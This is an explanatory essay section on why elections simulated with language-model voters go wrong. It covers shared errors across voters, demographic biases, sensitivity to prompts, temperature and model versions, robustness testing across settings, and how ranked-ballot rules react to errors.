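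## Errors that all simulated voters share

A simulated electorate usually comes from one language model called thousands of times. The training data and instructions are the same in every call, so a fault in either can shift thousands of ballots in the same direction. Adding voters does not reduce this error, because the new voters share it.

### What 10,000 simulated voters are worth

In the vote on banning cars from the high street, a simulated ballot scores +1 if it turns a real "no" into a "yes", −1 if it turns a real "yes" into a "no", and 0 if it is right. The average score is the share error for "yes". Suppose each score has variance σ², and any two voters' scores have correlation r. If r is positive, then when Ruth's ballot is wrong, other ballots are a little more likely to be wrong in the same direction.

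The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances of all pairs. With n voters there are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ², counting each pair in both orders. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

Var(share error) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

If the errors were independent, r would be 0 and the variance would be σ²/n. The correlated voters therefore carry only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones:

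effective number of voters = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With 10,000 voters and r = 0.01, this is 10,000 / 100.99, or about 99.

| Correlation r | 100 voters | 1,000 voters | 10,000 voters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | none |
| 0.001 | 91 | 500 | 909 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 91 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The effective number of voters cannot exceed 1/r. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) applies the variance formula to AI agents that vote on an answer, and *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies the effective number to repeated attempts at one problem. Survey researchers use the same factor, 1 + (n − 1)r, for interviews with people from one neighborhood, who tend to resemble each other.

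Suppose 15% of 10,000 simulated ballots are wrong, equally often in each direction on average, so that σ² is 0.15. If the errors are independent, the share error has a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and a 52 to 48 vote flips less than once in a million simulations. If the correlation between any two voters' errors is r = 0.01, the standard deviation rises to 3.9 points. The vote then flips about 30% of the time, even with a million voters, assuming the shared error follows a normal curve.

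A correlation of 0.01 is far too small to notice by comparing a few voters. If the whole electorate has a lean that varies from one simulated vote to the next with standard deviation s, the correlation is r = s²/σ². In this example, s = 3.9 points gives r = 0.01.

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, estimate how many people a simulation can replace by testing it on past questions with known human answers. For each question, they simulate k answers and compute a confidence interval, a range that should contain the real average. They then look for the largest k at which the intervals still contain the real average often enough. Simulating more answers than that only narrows the interval around the wrong value. In their example, the real share is 40% and the simulated share is 60%, and the interval excludes 40% once there are 18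 or more simulated answers.

Pew Research Center simulated thousands of people as digital twins, and the twins' answer shares were off by 12 points on average. A random poll of about 11 people would have roughly the same average error on an evenly split yes-or-no question.

### Fixed leans and leans that change

Some shared errors are the same in every vote, and others depend on the topic, the date or the model. Let b be the fixed part, s the standard deviation of the changing part, and v the variance that each voter's independent errors contribute. Then

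expected squared share error = b² + s² + v/n.

Adding simulated voters reduces only the error from their independent mistakes. If a model is 3 points too favorable to "yes" on average, and its lean varies from vote to vote with a standard deviation of 4 points, the typical (root-mean-square) error is 5 points even with unlimited voters. A researcher who knows the 3-point average from earlier votes can subtract it, but a typical error of 4 points remains.

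Data from a single election can't separate b from s. Verasight's simulated Senate voters leaned Republican on average across 14 races, but the same model simulated all 14 races and they shared an election date, so the lean could be permanent or peculiar to autumn 2026.

Pew Research Center's approval ratings for Donald Trump separate them a little better, because Pew simulated answers to the same question twice with the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. In the table, "Republicans" and "Democrats" include people who lean toward the party.

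| | All adults, real | All adults, simulated | Republicans, real | Republicans, simulated | Democrats, real | Democrats, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 47% | – | 84% | – | 10% | – |
| January 2026 | 37% | 46% | 72% | 88% | 6% | 7% |
| April 2026 | 34% | 46% | 69% | 88% | 5% | 8% |

The simulated figure stayed at 46% while real approval fell, so the error grew from 9 to 12 points in three months. A correction based on the January error would have left the April figure 3 points too high. Chance explains almost none of the error, because each simulation had about 5,000 twins or more, enough for independent errors to average out to well below a point. Running each twin separately, as Pew Research Center did, doesn't make their errors independent.

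Outdated knowledge may explain part of the error, but not all of it. The simulated total is close to Trump's real approval at the start of the term, which the model could have learned from its training data. But the simulated 88% among Republicans is higher than any of the seven real readings Pew took for that group. Pew also simulated more than 120 questions it had asked in earlier years, and the average error was 12 points regardless of how much opinion had changed since then. The model probably combined an old approval rating with an overestimate of Republicans' loyalty.

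Giving simulated voters the news does not necessarily fix this. When Morris and colleagues added a briefing on current news to the prompts, most answers got worse. The simulated voters treated the briefing's estimate of national opinion as an instruction for how to answer and converged on it, so giving every voter the same briefing added another shared source of error.

The lean also changes with the topic. The next table shows how many percentage points Pew's simulated shares were above or below the real ones.

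| Opinion | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of Trump (April) | +12 | +3 | +19 |
| Approve of US strikes against Iran | +12 | 0 | +26 |
| Say the US is doing enough to prevent civilian casualties in Iran | +10 | −9 | +29 |
| Accept immigration officers covering their faces | −21 | −10 | −32 |

The simulated Republicans were too supportive of Trump and of the strikes, but not supportive enough of masked immigration officers. Correcting for a general pro-Trump lean would have increased the error about masks.

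### The jury theorem and repeated runs

Condorcet's jury theorem is the usual reason to expect that more votes give a better answer. If n independent voters (an odd number) each pick the correct one of two options with probability p, the majority is correct with probability

P(majority correct) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over all k > n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. More voters push this toward 1 only if p is above one half. If p is below one half, they push it toward 0. A simulated electorate violates the assumption of independence. If its ballots have a common lean, the chance of getting the right winner levels off below 1, at about 70% in the example with r = 0.01.

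Researchers also rely on the theorem when they simulate one voter several times and keep the most frequent answer. If every run for every voter were independently wrong 15% of the time, the majority of five runs would be wrong only 2.7% of the time. For this ideal case, Qi and colleagues prove that if each run is wrong with probability at most δ < 1/2, the majority of K runs is wrong with probability at most exp(−2K(1/2 − δ)²). This bound soon becomes negligible as K grows.

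They then tested how far real models are from the ideal, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model from Meta that researchers can download and alter. The models simulated everyone in the American National Election Studies who had reported a vote for one of the two main presidential candidates and had a complete profile: 3,793 people in 2012, 1,978 in 2016 and 5,141 in 2020. Each profile contained race or ethnicity, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics, but not party, which would have made the task much easier.

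Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for 99.3% to 99.6% of people, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. In 2020, combining five runs raised Claude's accuracy from 84.7% to 84.8% and Llama's from 85.1% to 85.8%. If the errors had been independent, both would have risen to about 97%. By the formula for the effective number of voters, five Claude runs are equivalent to about 1.01 independent runs, and five Llama runs to at most 1.5.

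Qi and colleagues conclude that the runs are not independent. This is true across the electorate, since a wrong first run makes a wrong second run very likely. For any one person, however, the runs could be independent and still fail, because each run may have less than a 50% chance of being correct. Ruth votes "yes", but the model assigns a probability of 0.62 to "no". Repetition makes her simulated vote more consistent but less accurate. A single run is wrong 62% of the time, the majority of five runs 72%, and the majority of 101 runs about 99%.

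### Large group errors and small overall errors

The same study shows how errors shared within a group can disappear from the national total. The table gives the share of votes each model predicted correctly in a single run, the error in the Democrat's overall share, and the largest error for any group when Qi and colleagues divided voters by gender, education or race. All errors are in percentage points.

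| Model and election | Votes correct | Overall error | Largest by gender | Largest by education | Largest by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 2012 | 82.2% | 2.6 | 8.5 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| Claude, 2016 | 83.2% | 0.1 | 9.4 | 7.6 | 7.1 |
| Claude, 2020 | 84.7% | 3.1 | 10.7 | 10.9 | 12.4 |
| Llama, 2012 | 78.6% | 8.3 | 12.7 | 12.2 | 10.6 |
| Llama, 2016 | 81.8% | 4.7 | 14.0 | 17.1 | 14.2 |
| Llama, 2020 | 85.1% | 1.4 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 16.9 |

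Claude's 2016 total was almost perfect because it put the Democrat's share 9.4 points too low among men and 8.6 points too high among women, and these errors nearly canceled out. If 60% of the electorate had been men, the same errors would have made the Democrat's total 2.2 points too low, enough to flip a race that the Democrat really won by less than 4.4 points.

Claude exaggerated the gender gap threefold in all three elections. In 2020, the errors imply a real gap of about 5 points and a simulated gap of almost 20. Llama's gap was 2.3 to 3 times too large. Both models also made voters with no more than a high school education too Republican in every election.

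The errors about race were less stable. Over five runs, both models overestimated the Democrat's 2020 share among Native Americans by more than 13 points, but the data included only 89 Native Americans. Both models were within 1 point for Black voters.

To find the source of the errors, Qi and colleagues gave Claude only one fact about a voter and repeated the question 20 times. For each group, Claude chose the same candidate all 20 times. When the profile included only gender, every simulated man voted for one candidate and every simulated woman voted for the other. The other facts in the full profile weaken this stereotype but don't remove it. *Answering the persona, not the person* found a similar effect, which it calls over-determination. If a model gives one trait too much weight, it makes the same kind of mistake about everyone who has that trait.

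Qi and colleagues then removed one fact at a time from the full profiles for 2020. Each row below shows the errors for groups defined by that fact, before and after they removed it.

| Fact removed | Claude, largest error | Claude, average error | Llama, largest error | Llama, average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 12.4 → 18.5 | 4.3 → 6.1 | 13.6 → 12.4 | 4.9 → 6.9 |
| Gender | 10.7 → 6.2 | 7.1 → 5.4 | 4.9 → 3.8 | 3.8 → 2.3 |
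| Education | 10.9 → 3.9 | 4.8 → 2.1 | 6.3 → 7.2 | 3.5 → 3.4 |

None of these changes significantly lowered individual accuracy. Removing gender helped both models, because they had been exaggerating a small real difference. Removing education helped Claude and made no significant difference to Llama. Race is different because the real gaps are large and the rest of the profile can't replace it. When race was removed, the Democratic share that Claude predicted among Black voters fell from nearly correct to 18.5 points too low.

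Qi and colleagues instructed the models to be fair by considering each voter's own circumstances while not under-representing the voting preferences of that voter's racial or ethnic community. The instruction raised Claude's error for Native Americans in 2020 from 12.4 to 25.8 points, and its largest error for any racial group in 2012 from 5.1 to 14.0 points. But Claude's individual accuracy in 2020 rose slightly, from 84.7% to 85.0%, and its overall error fell from 3.1 to 2.6 points, so a researcher who checked only those two measures would have kept the instruction.

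A more elaborate prompt told the models to treat community preferences as separate from the individual evidence. It reduced Llama's overall error in 2012 from 8.3 to 1.9 points by moving all groups toward the Democrat, but lowered its accuracy by 2.9 points. Simulated men and less educated voters remained too Republican.

Qi and colleagues also added the same pattern of numbers, derived from the difference between profiles of White and non-White voters, to Llama's internal calculations for every voter. The common cause of the resulting changes is therefore known exactly. The addition changed 367 of the 5,141 votes in 2020, 315 toward the Democrat and 52 toward the Republican. The overall error rose from 1.4 to 6.6 points, while accuracy fell by only 0.6 points.

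The study covers two models and one series of surveys. The models may have seen published results for these elections, including how each group voted, so their errors could be larger for a new election.

### Does mixing models help?

Errors that don't cancel within one model might cancel across several. When researchers average the vote shares from different models, the error in the averaged share is the average of the models' signed errors. Qi and colleagues prove that this error can't be larger than the worst model's, though it can easily be larger than the best model's.

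Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) compares simulations of the same 6,700 people by GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6. The average error was 13.3 points for GPT-5.1 and 11.4 for Opus, and they did well on almost entirely different questions. The last column below shows the result of mixing the two models equally.

| Opinion | Real | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 | Equal mix |
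|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of Trump (2024 Trump voters) | 84% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Approve very strongly (2024 Trump voters) | 65% | 46% | 88% | 67% |
| Abortion should be legal in all or most cases | 60% | 62% | 48% | 55% |
| Dissatisfied with the way things are going in the country | 69% | 70% | 100% | 85% |
| There are clear solutions to most big issues | 56% | 25% | 57% | 41% |

The mix gives a nearly correct figure for strong approval, because GPT-5.1 tended to choose the ends of a scale and Opus the middle. It also correctly shows a majority for legal abortion, which GPT-5.1 alone did not. But it does not correct the figure for overall approval among Trump voters, which both models overestimated. On the last question, it shows a minority where there was a real majority, even though GPT-5.1 alone was almost exactly right.

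Morris and colleagues gained less from combining models. When they combined a GPT model with Claude, the overall error hardly changed, which they took as a sign that models from different companies share the remaining biases. Pew used single answers, which probably reflect each model's preference for extreme or moderate options more strongly than the probabilities Morris and colleagues used. Pew's two models may therefore have made more errors that cancelled each other out.

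Mixing models would also not remove the shared errors in Qi and colleagues' study. Averaging Claude's and Llama's results for 2020 would leave the Democrat's share more than 13 points too high among Native Americans and almost 7 points too low among men. Adding more models does not guarantee errors in both directions that would offset each other. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compared models' predictions from the 2024 presidential campaign with five polls. All nine model setups that could be scored overestimated how many voters had a favorable view of Kamala Harris, typically by 10 to 15 points, and internet access did not consistently help. These models predicted national percentages directly, without simulated voters, and some others refused to answer. The errors about Trump were smaller and went in both directions, so a mix might have worked better there.

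Another way to mix models is to have them decide each person's ballot by vote. This works only if the models are wrong about different people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake on multiple-choice knowledge questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared mistakes more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

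In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate how much error remains however many models vote. Applied to simulated ballots, their theory gives each model j a hidden score for each person,

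Zⱼ = √ρ U + √(1 − ρ) ξⱼ.

U is the same for all models and reflects how easy the person is to predict, while ξⱼ is independent for each model. Both follow a standard normal curve. Model j gets the ballot wrong if its score is below a threshold, which is Φ⁻¹(0.15) for a model that is wrong about 15% of people. With a great many models, the independent parts average out, and the majority is wrong whenever √ρ U alone is below the threshold. The share of wrong ballots therefore never falls below

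Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.15) / √ρ).

This is 1.9% for ρ = 0.25, 7.1% for ρ = 0.5 and 12.3% for ρ = 0.8. Mixing models can remove many wrong ballots if the models differ enough.

However, results from knowledge tests don't transfer directly to votes. A better model could answer a quiz question correctly, but if Ruth votes against everything in her profile, every model with that profile will probably get her wrong, and adding models can't supply the missing information. Such errors may still cancel in the total, because other people depart from their profiles in the opposite direction. The outcome of a majority vote depends much more on whether the models have the same lean than on whether they mispredict the same people, and the knowledge tests don't measure lean.

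Choosing models just because they disagree is not a reliable solution either. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) cites a 2003 study by Kuncheva and Whitaker that found only a weak and inconsistent link between the diversity of a group of predictors and the group's accuracy. Turkmen and colleagues got better results by adding models one at a time, each time choosing the one that contributed the most new information. They used questions with known answers to estimate how much information each model would add, so applying their method to simulated voters would require real ballots.

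## How prompts, profiles and sampling settings change the winner

Before running a simulated vote, a researcher has to decide how to word the question, what to put in the profiles, how random the answers should be and which model to use. Each choice applies to every simulated voter, so most of the errors it causes are shared and don't cancel in the count. Researchers can measure these errors more easily than most other errors, because they can change a setting and run the vote again.

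### Wording and order

*FlockVote* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) simulated the 2024 US presidential election in seven swing states, with 1,000 voters in each. The voters' profiles contained eight demographic traits but no party affiliation. The prompt summarized Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's proposals on the economy, immigration and abortion. The model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen-Max from April 2024, estimated how likely each person was to vote for Trump, Harris or neither. Trump won six of the seven states in the simulation and all seven in reality.

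The researchers also tried eight versions of the summary, all meant to be neutral. Harris's support in Pennsylvania ranged from 36.2% to 58.6%, so the choice of version could make her the winner in a state that Trump carried. Some of the edits removed a good deal of content, though Zhou and colleagues describe them as trivial. The version that produced the lowest support for Harris included the facts that inflation had reached a 40-year high and border crossings a record, along with descriptions of which voters might like each policy. The version that produced the highest support left all this out. Real voters know about inflation whether or not a pollster mentions it, but simulated voters' choices seem to depend much more on what is in the prompt.

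The order of the candidates can also matter. When the answer form listed Trump first, one simulated voter, a woman over 75, had a 0.3 probability of voting for Trump and 0.5 for Harris. When it listed Harris first, the two probabilities swapped. Zhou and colleagues print only three such cases, which don't show how common the problem is.

Order effects are easier to cancel than most shared errors. If being listed second adds 3 points to a candidate's share, a simulation that uses one order for everyone is off by 3 points. If it uses each order for half the voters, the two errors roughly cancel. Averaging over both name orders, as Duan and colleagues do, works the same way.

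Errors are harder to correct when the list of options is longer. *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) compared 180 university students with 180 simulated voters, all choosing among 24 projects for the city of Zurich. It compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of projects in the same order, 0 if they agree on half the pairs and −1 if they agree on none.

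When Yang and colleagues reversed the list of projects, the new ranking by Llama 2, an early model from Meta, had a τ of −0.2 with its original ranking, meaning the two rankings disagreed on about 60% of pairs. GPT-4 was less affected by the reversed list, but reversing only the projects' ID numbers moved some of its least popular projects up the ranking. Neither model simply favored projects near the top, so subtracting a fixed bonus for early places would not have helped. The simulated voters' explanations looked convincing in every version, and the problem showed only in the totals.

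The type of ballot matters too. Students produced similar rankings whether they approved projects, ranked them or distributed points, with an average τ of 0.81 between methods. The average was 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for Llama 2.

Other changes in wording do little. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) tested several versions of an instruction to answer consistently and found only small differences. The models in that test already had half of each person's answers, which probably left less for the instruction to influence, whereas Zhou and colleagues' profiles did not even include a party. Results were mixed in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), where accuracy in predicting party choice varied with the prompt but the study's broader patterns stayed the same.

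### What is in the profile, and who wrote it

More information about a voter often makes the simulated ballot more accurate. Yang and colleagues first told GPT-4 only that it was a university student in Zurich, and it strongly favored transport projects. They then added each student's district, favorite types of project and concern about cost. With these profiles, the simulated and real five-project ballots had roughly 2.3 projects in common instead of 1.5, and τ between the two overall rankings rose from 0.39 to 0.54. The profiles weakened the simulated voters' shared preference for transport, but made them stick to their own districts and interests more than real students did.

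Adding a trait to voter profiles can correct the simulated winner in one state but make vote shares less accurate in others. In a test on the 2020 election, Zhou and colleagues added education to profiles with six other traits, which corrected the winner in Wisconsin. But it moved the Republican share further from the real one in California, Georgia and Michigan. In Georgia, the simulated share fell from 45.4% to 41.9%, while the real share was 49.9%.

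Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, compared more than 70,000 simulated answers with those of real Americans. Adding a profile did not clearly improve the match overall. Accuracy barely changed on most questions, but it fell sharply on a few questions and for some underrepresented groups.

Researchers often lack data on people's jobs, beliefs or hobbies, and a language model can make them up. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested what this does to simulated US elections. They used six models to write about a million profiles, of four kinds:

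- census traits only, such as age, sex, race and state
- census traits plus facts that a model picked from fixed lists, such as income and occupation
- all of these plus open-ended facts from the model, such as party and hobbies
- a free description that the model wrote from the census traits.

In a simulation of the 2024 election with Llama 3.1 70B, profiles built only from census data came closest to the real result. The more of the profile the model wrote, the further left the result moved, until Harris won every state. Li and colleagues found the same shift in simulations of 2016 and 2020, and also when one model wrote the profiles and another cast the votes. Prompts that asked for neutrality made little difference.

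Li and colleagues suspect that the tone of the profiles is partly responsible. The free descriptions were full of words such as "love", "proud" and "community" and rarely mentioned hardship. A simpler explanation is also possible for the third kind of profile. If a model generates too many Democrats, that largely determines the result before any votes are simulated. Li and colleagues also counted single choices instead of probabilities, and this rounding may have made the drift look larger. As in ElectionSim, there are no real ballots to trace the error to.

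Information that the model generates about a voter can also help. In *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2024) built their simulation in three stages. The first prompt contained only demographic traits. The second added the parties' policies and the candidates' biographies. In the third, the model first placed each person on a scale from liberal to conservative, then used that placement to predict the vote. The table shows the average error in the Republican share of the two-party vote, in percentage points and weighted by electoral votes. Negative numbers mean the simulation was too Democratic.

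| Prompt | GPT-4o, 2020 | GPT-4o, 2024 | Llama 3.1 70B, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic traits | −22.8 | −21.4 | −20.0 |
| Plus policies and biographies | −15.0 | −26.0 | −10.2 |
| Plus a political label from the model | +0.3 | −3.0 | −5.4 |

Adding the policies and biographies reduced the lean in two columns and increased it in the third. On 2016 survey data, GPT-4o leaned toward the Republican instead. With demographic traits alone, it gave the Republican 63% of the vote, compared with 48% in the survey.

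The political label helped in all three columns, but it made ideology a much stronger predictor of the simulated vote than it is of real votes. Even the best version for 2024 had Harris winning Georgia, Michigan, Nevada and Pennsylvania, all of which Trump carried. With the same three-stage method, DeepSeek-V3's results were 14.6 points too Democratic.

Li's and Yu's results don't contradict each other. A made-up trait helps if about the right number of people get it and it predicts their votes about as well as the real trait would. Surveys show how many Americans call themselves liberal or conservative, so a researcher can check the first condition before simulating any votes.

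Asking the model to reason before it votes has less effect. Yang and colleagues found that it did not significantly change how well simulated ballots matched the students' ballots, and *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) likewise found no significant difference from asking directly.

### Temperature and repeated runs

Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely answer. If the model assigns probability pᵢ to answer i at temperature 1, then at temperature T it picks that answer with probability

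pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T), summed over all possible answers j.

The model gives Ruth a 62% chance of voting "no". At temperature 0.5 this becomes 73%, at temperature 2 it becomes 56%, and as the temperature approaches zero it becomes 100%. (The formula assumes a one-word answer. If the model reasons first, temperature also affects every word of the reasoning.)

These changes don't necessarily cancel in the count. In the earlier mayoral election, A had 52% support in a group with 55% of the voters and 20% support in the rest of the town. If the model knows these probabilities exactly and gives one answer per voter, A's average share depends on the temperature:

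| Temperature | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's simulated share | 55% | 38% | 32% | 38% | 43% |

A's true share of the vote is 37.6%, and A loses at every temperature in the table except zero. A researcher might choose zero because repeated runs then usually give the same result, but here they would elect the wrong mayor. Taking each voter's most frequent answer from many runs at temperature 1 also makes A win, but averaging the runs doesn't.

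High temperatures mostly add random errors, which change many ballots but can leave the overall result almost unchanged. When Yang and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature from 1 to 1.5, the simulated ballots became much more varied, but τ with the students' ranking fell only from 0.39 to 0.37.

Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, simulated people from a Turkish survey at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.3. The standard deviation of the answers stayed at about half the human level throughout. Özkan argues that temperature varies the answers for one profile, while the missing variation is between profiles. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, higher temperatures made each simulated person less consistent. Higher temperatures and two other attempts to add variety produced about twice as much change of opinion over ten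 days as real people showed.

### Models and versions

Zhou and colleagues repeated their simulation with other models and a later version of Qwen-Max. The last row gives the real result.

| Model | States won by Trump, out of 7 | Trump's lead in Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max, April 2024 | 6 | 4 points |
| Qwen-Max, September 2024 | 2 | −1 point |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 4 points |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 7 | 23 points |
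| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7 | 25 points |
| Mistral Nemo | 7 | 29 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 32 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7 | 43 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 56 points |
| Real election | 7 | 2 points |

Between the April and September versions of Qwen-Max, the simulated winner changed from Trump to Harris in four states. Zhou and colleagues used the April version for their main results and call this choice "fortuitous". With the September version, they would have reported that Harris won most of the swing states. Six other models got every winner right, but they gave Trump a lead of at least 23 points in Pennsylvania, so they would probably also have given him many states that Harris won.

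The effect of wording also depends on the model. In Georgia, Trump led by almost 22 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in this comparison, but Harris led by about 2 points in another test of the same model that also used a neutral summary. The paper includes short and long versions of that summary, which may explain the difference.

Version changes still matter, even though all of these models are old. According to *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), companies can change how a model behaves without announcing it, and studies of simulated respondents usually report only one version. Given the same prompt, ChatGPT rated political and social groups differently in July 2023 than in April, after an update in June. Recording the exact version and date lets others repeat a simulation, at least until the company withdraws the model.

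### There is no best setting

In two studies reported in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) looked for a single combination of settings that worked best everywhere, which researchers could then agree to use. He varied the model, the temperature or reasoning effort, the prompt format and the information about each person.

The first study used 252 combinations of settings to simulate 85 people's answers to two psychological questionnaires. The real correlation between the two scores was 0.26, and the simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. In one case, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 changed the correlation from 0.24 to −0.18. Some of this variation is noise from the small sample. When Cummins split the 85 people into random halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, about as much as a simulated correlation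 differed from the real one.

The second study used 500 people and repeated a test by Argyle and colleagues. The test checks whether simulated answers are related to each other in the same way as real ones, for example whether party is as closely linked to church attendance. Cummins measured the strength of each link among real people and in the simulation, and correlated the two sets of numbers. Across the 53 combinations that produced usable results, this correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. It was 0.72 in Argyle and colleagues' original simulation.

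The best combination in the second study was GPT-3.5 Turbo at temperature 1.5 with a full profile. In the first study, the same model, temperature and level of detail did worse than about three quarters of the other combinations. Cummins did not simulate election winners, but the result is a reason not to copy settings just because they worked on a different question.

### Testing many settings

A researcher can test how much the result depends on the choice of setting instead of searching for the best one. Cummins recommends a version of this test.

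1. List the choices and, for each one, the options a competent researcher could defend before seeing any results. A summary that deliberately favors one candidate does not belong on the list.
2. Publish the list before running the simulation, so that nobody can later drop the inconvenient settings.
3. Run every combination on the same profiles. If there are too many combinations, run a random selection.
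4. Keep a record of failed runs. In Cummins's second study, 13 of the 66 combinations produced no usable overall result, in part because some models refused to predict people's race, gender or age.
5. Report the lowest and highest share for each option, the fraction of runs it wins, and how much each choice changes the result on average.

Suppose the town tests its vote on closing the high street to cars. The researcher has three fair wordings of the question, two orders for the answers, short and long profiles, and two models, X and Y. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 settings. Each run covers all the town's voters and adds up their probabilities of voting "yes", so random draws don't affect the result. The table shows the simulated "yes" share in each run.

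| Wording and first answer | X, long profile | X, short profile | Y, long profile | Y, short profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1, "yes" first | 57.2% | 54.2% | 51.2% | 48.2% |
| Wording 1, "no" first | 56.2% | 53.2% | 50.2% | 47.2% |
| Wording 2, "yes" first | 56.3% | 53.3% | 50.3% | 47.3% |
| Wording 2, "no" first | 55.3% | 52.3% | 49.3% | 46.3% |
| Wording 3, "yes" first | 54.5% | 51.5% | 48.5% | 45.5% |
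| Wording 3, "no" first | 53.5% | 50.5% | 47.5% | 44.5% |

"Yes" wins 15 runs and "no" wins 9, with "yes" shares from 44.5% to 57.2%. Switching from model Y to model X raises the "yes" share by 6 points on average, and using the long profile instead of the short one raises it by 3. Wording changes the average by up to 2.7 points, and the order of the answers changes it by 1 point. "Yes" wins all 12 runs with model X but only 3 of 12 with model Y, so a researcher who used only model X might call the result robust because it holds under every wording, order and profile.

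The score of 15 to 9 depends on what the researcher put on the list, so it doesn't mean that "yes" has a 62.5% chance of winning the real vote. Adding a third model that behaves like X would make the score 27 to 9, and adding one that behaves like Y would make it 18 to 18, even though the town is the same. The test shows that these simulations can't determine who would win.

### When the settings agree

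If "yes" had won all 24 runs, it could still lose the real vote. The simulated share in run j is

simulated share = real share + c + dⱼ,

where c is the average error across all the runs and dⱼ is the extra error of run j. Comparing two runs shows the difference between their values of d, but c is the same in both and drops out. In the example, the average simulated share is 51%. If real support is 46%, then c is 5 points, and no comparison between the runs would reveal it. The runs can share such an error because they use the same profiles, lack the same facts about the voters or rely on models with similar training data.

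Özkan's simulation of a past Turkish election is an extreme case. It predicted people's votes from their values, without their party preferences, and gave the largest party 88% of the vote, compared with 42.6% in the real election. Every model and reasoning mode that Özkan tried identified the right leading party but wrongly gave it a large majority.

Most settings can also produce the same wrong winner. Zhou and colleagues simulated Georgia's vote with six model versions, running each once with a neutral summary of the candidates' policies and once without. Harris won 8 of the 12 runs, by up to 16 points, but Trump won the real vote.

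## Errors on ranked ballots

A ranked ballot lists the options in order of preference, which gives a model more ways to be wrong. Three candidates can appear in six orders, and ten candidates in about 3.6 million. Many simulated ballots will therefore be partly right, for example with the correct favorite but the wrong second choice. Such an error can change the outcome only if the aggregation rule uses the places on the ballot that are wrong.

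### One election under several rules

Suppose 100 voters rank three candidates for mayor, A, B and C. Of these voters, 41 rank A first, B second and C third (A > B > C), 30 vote B > A > C, and 29 vote C > B > A. Plurality counts only first choices, so A wins with 41 votes. The three main kinds of ranked rule all elect B.

- Instant runoff removes the candidate with the fewest first choices and moves those ballots to their next choice, repeating this until someone has more than half. Here C drops out, all 29 of C's ballots move to B, and B beats A by 59 to 41.
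- The Borda count gives points for each place, in this case 2, 1 and 0. B gets 130 points, A gets 112 and C gets 58.
- Condorcet-type rules compare the candidates in pairs. B beats A by 59 to 41 and C by 71 to 29. A candidate who beats every other one is a Condorcet winner, and these rules always elect such a candidate if there is one.

Suppose the simulation gets one ballot wrong, turning a B > A > C voter into C > B > A. B now has 29 first choices and C has 30, so B is eliminated instead of C. B's ballots move to A, who becomes mayor by 70 votes to 30. The simulation is 99% accurate, and its only error makes A win despite moving A from second place to last on that ballot. Borda still elects B, by 129 points to 111, and B still wins both pairwise comparisons.

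Other errors do more damage under other rules. Each row below starts again from the real ballots.

| Simulated error | Instant runoff | Borda | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 voter: B > A > C becomes C > B > A | A | B | B |
| 19 voters: A > B > C becomes A > C > B | B | A | B |
| 10 voters: C > B > A becomes C > A > B | A | A | A |

In the second row, all the errors are in the lower places on A's ballots. Instant runoff never uses those places, because A stays in the count until the end. Under Borda, each error takes a point from B, and 19 of them leave B with 111 points to A's 112. With 22 such errors, pairwise comparison would fail too. C would beat B by 51 to 49, B would still beat A, and A would still beat C, forming a cycle with no Condorcet winner.

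The errors in the third row change the result under all three rules because C's supporters decide the contest between A and B. A model can therefore predict every first choice correctly and still produce the wrong winner.

### Why elimination order matters

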